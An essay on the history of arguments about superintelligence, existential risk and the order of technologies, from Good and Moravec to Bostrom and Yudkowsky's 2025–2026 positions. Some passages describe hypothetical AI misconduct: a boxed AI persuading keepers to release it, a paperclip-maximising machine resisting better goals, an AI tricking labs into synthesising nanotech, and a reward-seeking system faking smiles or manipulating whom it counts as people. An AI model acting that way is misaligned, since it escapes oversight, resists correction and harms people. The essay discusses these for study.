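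The change was gradual and continued after the 2001 work. Readers' comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) place the decisive realisation in late 2002, and quote Yudkowsky as saying that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." One commenter, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on making it friendly first would be beaten and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky, who had given up racing, answered that people could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time available.

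### Who had read whom

Several of the links between these writers are on record:

| Reader | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moravec read Drexler | Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* in October 1986, two years before *Mind Children* |
| Vinge read Drexler | He cites and criticises him in his 1993 paper |
| Yudkowsky read Vinge | Yudkowsky writes that a sentence in Vinge's *True Names* decided how he would spend his life |
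| Yudkowsky read Drexler | Yudkowsky cites *Engines of Creation*, though he misdates it to 1984 |
| Yudkowsky drew on the Extropians | Yudkowsky names their discussion of nanotechnological war among the arguments that convinced him |
| Yudkowsky answered More, Hanson and Bostrom | Yudkowsky replies to each of them by name in 1998 |

Yudkowsky's link to Moravec is less certain. lukeprog cites Moravec's 1988 passage on asteroids and viruses as an example of the idea that people may need to rush towards AI to reduce other existential threats. That idea fits Yudkowsky's position in 1999 at least as well, but Yudkowsky traces his version to the argument about nanotechnology. He may have absorbed some of Moravec's thinking indirectly, since he grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a 1990 book by the journalist Ed Regis that features both Moravec and Drexler. Their arguments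 also differ, because Moravec wanted a growing civilisation that could outlast any disaster, while Yudkowsky wanted a single machine built in time to prevent a nanotechnology disaster.

Yudkowsky's 1997 plan matches the one Good suggested in 1982, and both men said that philosophers had already spent 2,500 years on the problem. There is no sign that Yudkowsky borrowed from Good. His account of the plan doesn't mention Good, and anyone who dates philosophy from the ancient Greeks will arrive at the same figure.

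The institute eventually cited Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with his 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion. It omits his claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine, and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe.

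## What existential-risk writers kept and changed, 2002–2008

Bostrom worked among the people who had argued about nanotechnology in the 1990s. In April 2001 he presented an early version of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. In the published paper he thanks Brian Atkins, who had helped Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute, as well as Hanson and Bill Joy. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. But he reached this view by listing every way he could think of that humanity might lose its future, and a badly made superintelligence was near the top of the list.

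Bostrom had already argued in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁷. He expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers passed them in 2005 and 2018, both within his ranges.

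### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or ruin its potential for good. The phrase does not mention human beings. If Moravec's machines replaced people and filled the galaxy, intelligent life from Earth would not be extinct, and whether this was a disaster would depend on what the machines were like. Bostrom sorts the possible disasters into four kinds:

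- A *bang* is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose.
- In a *crunch*, people live on but never develop much further.
- In a *shriek*, an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what would have been possible and desirable. For example, one uploaded person might become superintelligent and stop everyone else from following.
- In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

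Bostrom's main example of a whimper resembles the future Moravec had looked forward to. Uploads and other machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they evolve quickly. Some spend resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, activities that people value but that bring no competitive advantage. Suppose two groups of machines start out equal. One grows by 10% a year, and the other by 9% because it spends a little on music and play. After 1,000 years, the slower-growing group owns about one ten-thousandth as much as the other. If nobody enforces property rights, it may not survive.

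Moravec wanted civilisation to grow fast enough to outlast any disaster and was content to let competition decide what it became, but Bostrom thought that competition might have to stop. A society that taxed the machines without hobbies would lose ground to societies that did not, so the tax would work only if a single authority governed them all. Bostrom called this authority a "singleton" and suggested that it could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. In the second case, superintelligence would protect people's values from a danger that other machines had created.

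Under Bostrom's definition of a crunch, people who gave up advanced technology for good would never realise their potential. He counts that as an existential disaster even if they lived happily for another million years, and concludes that without technology the chances of avoiding existential disaster are nil. Moravec had reached a similar conclusion by arguing that an asteroid or a virus would eventually kill a stagnant species. Bostrom's conclusion follows from his definition, which someone who would be satisfied with a million years of happy village life has no reason to accept.

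He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely bang, followed by nuclear war, the world being a computer simulation that somebody turns off, and badly programmed superintelligence. Asteroids came tenth. In his example of bad programming, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

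The natural disasters that dominated Moravec's list are near the bottom of Bostrom's. They had not wiped out humanity in hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thought they were unlikely to do so in the next century or two. Overall, he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He gave no time frame, which makes the figure hard to use. A 25% chance spread over a century is about 0.3% a year, but over a thousand years it is about 0.03% a year.

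Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for people who want to help humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, a benefit such as ending poverty ten years earlier counts for little if it makes a disaster even slightly more likely, because a disaster would affect all later generations.

### The case for superintelligence first

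Bostrom did not expect bans on profitable technologies to hold everywhere, and with a self-copying weapon one breach could be fatal. He thought people had a better chance of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before engineered germs.

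He thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting, despite its dangers, because it would help against so many other threats. It could advise governments and greatly speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the arrival of dangerous replicators and defences against them. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading people instead of building an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

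In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), he gave the argument in a single paragraph:

1. If superintelligence is possible, people will probably build it sooner or later, so they will have to take that gamble whatever else they do.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce or remove other existential risks, including nanotechnological war and terrorism.
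3. If superintelligence comes first, people may therefore avoid the risk from nanotechnology.
4. If nanotechnology comes first, they must survive it and then face superintelligence as well.

Bostrom concluded that people would probably face the least risk if they developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He now describes the paper on his website as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth", but it contains the clearest argument for haste by any of these writers.

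An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and removes the danger from nanotechnology if it goes well. The chance of survival is 70%. Now suppose nanotechnology comes first with a 20% risk, and superintelligence follows with a risk of 25%, slightly lower because people have had longer to prepare. The chance of surviving both is

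0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

so superintelligence should come first. But if people use the delay well enough to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance becomes

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

and the ranking reverses. With these figures, nanotechnology should come first if the delay brings the later risk below 12.5%.

Bostrom's argument is sound if the risk from superintelligence stays about the same whenever it arrives. In 2002 he had said that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce that risk. This is probably true of the technology itself, since it would not help anyone work out how to give an AI good goals. But his argument leaves out that people could spend the intervening years learning how to do it.

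His advice to take great care while hurrying also needs some way of deciding when to stop being careful and build the machine. Let *a* be the current chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, *k* the rate at which research reduces that chance each year, and *h* the yearly risk from everything else. If a good superintelligence would end all the other risks, waiting is worthwhile as long as

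*ka*/(1 − *a*) > *h*

With *a* at 30% and *k* at 5%, the left side is about 2.1%. If other dangers total 0.3% a year, people should wait about 33 years, by which time *a* has fallen below 6%. Their chance of surviving both the wait and the machine is then about 85%, compared with 70% if they build it immediately. If the other dangers total 3% a year, they should build it immediately. Neither Good, who had called for an early machine, nor Bostrom in 2003 estimated the danger from waiting or the benefit of preparation.

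### What Bostrom meant by care

Bostrom wanted the machine's top goal to be friendliness towards people, and cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. He did not expect confinement to be enough, because even a superintelligence that could only exchange text with its keepers might persuade them to let it out. He mentioned Yudkowsky's small experiments on this, in which a person played the machine.

He argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. A friend who cares about you does not want to become someone who would hurt you. Similarly, a machine judges a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and will normally reject a change that makes them harder to achieve. This answers de Garis's fear that a self-modifying machine would drift from any purpose its makers gave it, as long as the machine has a clear top goal and understands what a change would do.

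The same argument implies that a mistake in a superintelligence's goal would be permanent. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and would resist anyone who tried to give it a better goal.

Bostrom suggested that people could avoid describing a good future in detail by asking the machine to estimate what they would have wanted if they had thought for much longer, with better memories and more intelligence. Good had similarly proposed in 1982 to let the machine solve the problems of ethics. Bostrom saw more clearly than Good that the machine must have the right motives before anyone asks. He also worried that its makers might build it to serve only themselves. He thought its benefits could be so vast that people need not haggle over exact shares as long as everybody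 got one, since even a tiny share might give someone a very long and very good life.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

By this time Yudkowsky had given up racing to build superintelligence. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as of January that year he could find no major works to cite on the catastrophic risks of AI. The finished chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays by specialists in different dangers.

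The chapter compares an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. The workers piled up uranium and graphite layer by layer. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further atomic fissions that each fission causes. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At the 57th layer *k* passed 1, and Fermi let the pile run at 1.0006, which doubled its activity every two minutes.

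It was that slow only because uranium releases a few of its neutrons after a delay of about ten seconds, which makes the average generation last a tenth of a second. Two minutes then contain 1,200 generations, and

1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2

If the reaction could have sustained itself without the delayed neutrons, activity would have doubled about every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to reach for a control rod.

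Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first is that slow progress in AI research is a poor guide to how fast a finished AI would improve, just as the years of work on the pile were a poor guide to the speed of neutrons. The second is that steady work can produce a sudden jump, because a machine's self-improvement will stall if each improvement leads to 0.9994 more, but run away if each leads to 1.0006. Turing had also compared minds to an atomic pile in 1950, and Good's "critical size" of 1959 is much the same idea. The analogy shows that such a jump is possible, but not that a mind has anything like a constant *k*.

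If the jump is possible, people cannot rely on correcting the machine afterwards. Yudkowsky did not object to watching the AI against its will, rewriting it without its consent or holding a button that rewards it, but he ruled out any safety plan that depended on these precautions. He considered none of them safe unless the AI did not want to hurt people. Good's proviso was that the machine would explain how to control it, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a machine that people would not need to control.

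Eliezer Yudkowsky worried less about a hostile AI than about an indifferent one. In his best-known sentence on the subject, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but people are made of atoms it can use for something else. To get hold of them, he suggested, it might work out how proteins fold, email its designs to laboratories that make DNA to order, and use money or a trick to get somebody to mix the contents of the packages. The resulting molecules would build better ones, and then better ones still. He guessed this might take about a week, but added that a superintelligence would probably find a quicker way.

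This complicates the question of order, because a superintelligence that arrives first may develop nanotechnology a week later. If it is friendly, it can also build the defences, but if not, people face both dangers at once. The 30% in the example above must cover that possibility.

Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology and added another reason. Nanotechnology would produce enormously powerful computers, which would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it but would not help them make it friendly. In the example, nanotechnology might then raise the later risk from AI to 40%, cutting the chance of surviving both to 48%. He joked that every 18 months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". The order he wanted was slightly different from the one he had raced for in 1999, because he no longer thought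 that just any superintelligence would do. Building one early would not help if nobody knew how to make it friendly.

### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky wrote that a machine can go wrong in two ways. Its makers may want the wrong thing, or they may want the right thing but write a program that does something else. As an example of the first, he imagined a programmer who builds a political system such as communism or libertarianism into an AI. The early communists expected communism to make workers happier and richer. An AI with happiness as its goal could try something else if it found that communism had failed, but an AI with communism as its goal would carry on.

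His example of the second was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, then wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. Yudkowsky replied with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about an army program trained to find hidden tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly in the laboratory but did no better than chance afterwards, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the program had learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence that had learned to value smiles might similarly cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

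In an email to several mailing lists in June 2006, Hibbard protested at this treatment of his idea. He wrote that he had never said the machines should learn the way the army's program did. Anyone able to build a superintelligence, he argued, could also build a recogniser better than any person, and people are not fooled by molecular smiley faces. He had also revised his idea in 2004, with a design in which one part of the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, checking its results against what people agreed with, while another part learned how to act. Yudkowsky acknowledged the reply in a footnote but kept the passage.

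Hibbard was right to complain that his critic had attacked an old version. His defence is less convincing, because a recogniser can recognise every existing face better than people do and still misclassify objects that nobody has made yet. A superintelligence seeking the highest possible score would have a reason to make such objects. Constant relearning would help if people could correct each mistake before it spread. But it depends on agreement from those the machine already recognises as people, and a superintelligence could influence both what they agreed to and whom it recognised.

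### Public regulation

Hibbard believed that the public should decide the machines' motives. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he argued that people have come to treat each other more and more as equals partly because they are about equally intelligent. He thought that a person can know roughly 200 others well, but that a machine that knew everybody well could predict and manipulate whole economies, and whoever controlled its motives would control society.

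He called for a broad movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to demand that governments regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He proposed treaties to extend the rules to other countries and public funding to help regulated projects stay ahead of illegal ones. He took a position between Joy, who wanted to give up the technology, and libertarians, who opposed any regulation. He also made a limited version of the claim that superintelligent machines could save humanity. He thought banned technologies would become easier to build in secret every year, and that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting them. He therefore thought it safer to develop such machines under regulation than to wait for an outlaw to surprise everyone.

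Hibbard wanted the machines to value everyone's long-term satisfaction with life and to help the least happy people first. He noticed that a machine might raise the average by killing people it could not make happy. To prevent this, he proposed that it keep counting such people after death as maximally unhappy. This was meant to close one loophole, and the need for it suggests that a government would have to find many others.

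Yudkowsky doubted that politics could work in time. He described three kinds of plan: those that need everyone's cooperation, which he called unworkable; those that need a majority and take decades; and those that a small group can carry out alone. He thought raising $100 million would be far easier than changing world politics. If the first AI to pass some threshold could either destroy humanity or protect it from every later AI, one careful group could save everybody by building that AI first, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt. Hibbard expected more time because he thought a superintelligence would have to learn about the world from long experience of people, which would be slow and hard to hide.

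Three other writers on human extinction mentioned machine intelligence, but none made survival depend on building it. The philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* (1996) Bostrom cites, gave humanity roughly a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries. He discussed replacement by computers as one of the dangers and saw self-contained artificial habitats on Earth and in space as insurance. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave civilisation even odds of lasting until 2100 and also put some hope in settlements away from Earth. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner placed superintelligent robots among the hazards for governments to manage, with better cost–benefit analysis and more scientifically literate lawyers.

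### What was new

Both the older writers and the existential-risk writers expected superintelligence to be enormously powerful. They disagreed about what it should save and what would happen if nobody took special care.

| | Good, 1965 | Moravec, 1978–1988 | Kurzweil, 1999–2001 | Bostrom, 2002–2003 | Yudkowsky, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machines save | The human race | Human culture | People now alive, as individuals | Intelligent life from Earth and its potential | Humanity and its future |
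| Expected result without special effort | Probably good | Machines replace people and carry on their culture | People merge with machines | A serious risk of disaster | Disaster |
| Source of safety | The machine's advice on how to control it | Growth and spread into space | Merging, and better defences | A friendly top goal and the right order of technologies | An AI that does not want to do harm and stays that way |
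| Reason for haste or delay | Haste, because survival depends on an early machine | Haste, because of rival nations and natural disasters | People cannot stop, and delay costs lives | Careful haste, to get there before nanotechnology | Friendliness must come before powerful AI |
| Weight given to future generations | Little discussed | Great, though they are machines | Small beside people now alive | Overriding | Very great |

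The biggest change is in the second row. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil all expected the ordinary course of research to produce an outcome they could welcome. Yudkowsky expected it to kill everyone unless somebody solved a hard technical problem first. He allowed that the problem might be beyond human ability, but thought it more likely that people could solve it and wouldn't get around to it in time. Bostrom was less pessimistic but agreed that the choice of the machines' goals might determine the outcome.

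Good had anticipated more of this than his 1965 paper suggests. By 1970 he had raised the possibility that machines would exterminate people, stressed the importance of the machines' aims, and argued that even an unlikely outcome deserves attention if it is enormous. Bostrom made the same argument about unlikely outcomes in 2002. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that superintelligence may be the last invention people ever need to make. He does not cite Good for this, though he cites Vinge, who had quoted Good's passage on the idea.

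Good had not explained why a machine would keep its original goals, how a well-meant goal could lead to a galaxy full of paperclips, or why the order of inventions matters. Wiener had come close to explaining how a well-meant goal could go wrong when he used the story of the monkey's paw. Yudkowsky wrote about the order of inventions before Bostrom did, but Bostrom turned Yudkowsky's plan into a general policy that also applied to germs and vaccines. Bostrom also defined existential risk so that a future could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

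Yudkowsky returned to a claim much like Good's opening sentence. At the end of his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, he wrote that he suspected "our alternatives boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct". He asked readers to imagine a person who never ages. To live a million years in a world as dangerous as ours, that person would have to avoid driving and even crossing the road. Similarly, for an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would have to keep its risk of extinction below about one in 1.4 million a year. Yudkowsky did not believe that institutions run by people like us could do that.

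This argument is better than Good's because it explains why intelligence is what people lack. It also shares the weakness of Moravec's, since a risk that takes thousands of years to add up gives no reason to hurry. Yudkowsky did not use it to argue for hurrying. He called superintelligence the way out of the dangerous period, but also "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

### Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2025 and 2026

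Both men still hold parts of these views, but they have moved in opposite directions. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) places in the line of thought that began with Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title almost literally. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current methods, and they want governments to uphold an international ban on building it, by force if necessary. Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, published a draft of such an agreement the same year.

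In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky would have called a worldwide ban on advanced AI unworkable because it needs everyone's cooperation. He also wrote that nobody could control the raw materials of AI, because even wristwatches and dishwashers contained computers. The most powerful systems now come from enormous data centres, which are much easier to find, so a group of strong countries might be able to impose a ban on the rest. He had another reason to change his mind. His nightmare in 2008 was that researchers would perfect powerful methods that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI, such as opaque neural networks, and today's leading systems are neural networks.

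He has not given up on greater intelligence. He has said he hopes a long halt would give people time to enhance their own intelligence. In the 2006 draft, he compared this to enlarging a bird to the size of a jumbo jet, and warned that waiting for it could be fatal if AI was easier to build.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, mainly old age. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly towards superintelligence and perhaps pause briefly near the end, although he warns that a badly managed pause could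 do more harm than good.

The earlier formula shows why this point of view favours speed. Someone with about 40 years left has a roughly 2.5% chance of dying each year. Adding the 0.3% from other dangers brings *h* to 2.8%, which is more than the 2.1% that another year of preparation is worth when *a* is 30% and *k* is 5%. That person should want the machine now, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait 33 years. Bostrom had noticed this conflict in 2002. He wrote that an 80-year delay would itself be an existential disaster if a good future had to include most people then alive, but he declined to say whether it had to include them.

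Kurzweil had made much the same promise to his readers, and the same objection applies. A surgical patient consents to the operation and risks only his own life, whereas anyone who builds a superintelligence risks everyone's. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, discusses the paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

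In the introduction to the version he posted online, Bostrom writes that anyone judging which timeline is best would have to consider other important factors. He had also planned to analyze the question from the standpoint of existential risk, but left that for future work "which might never get done".
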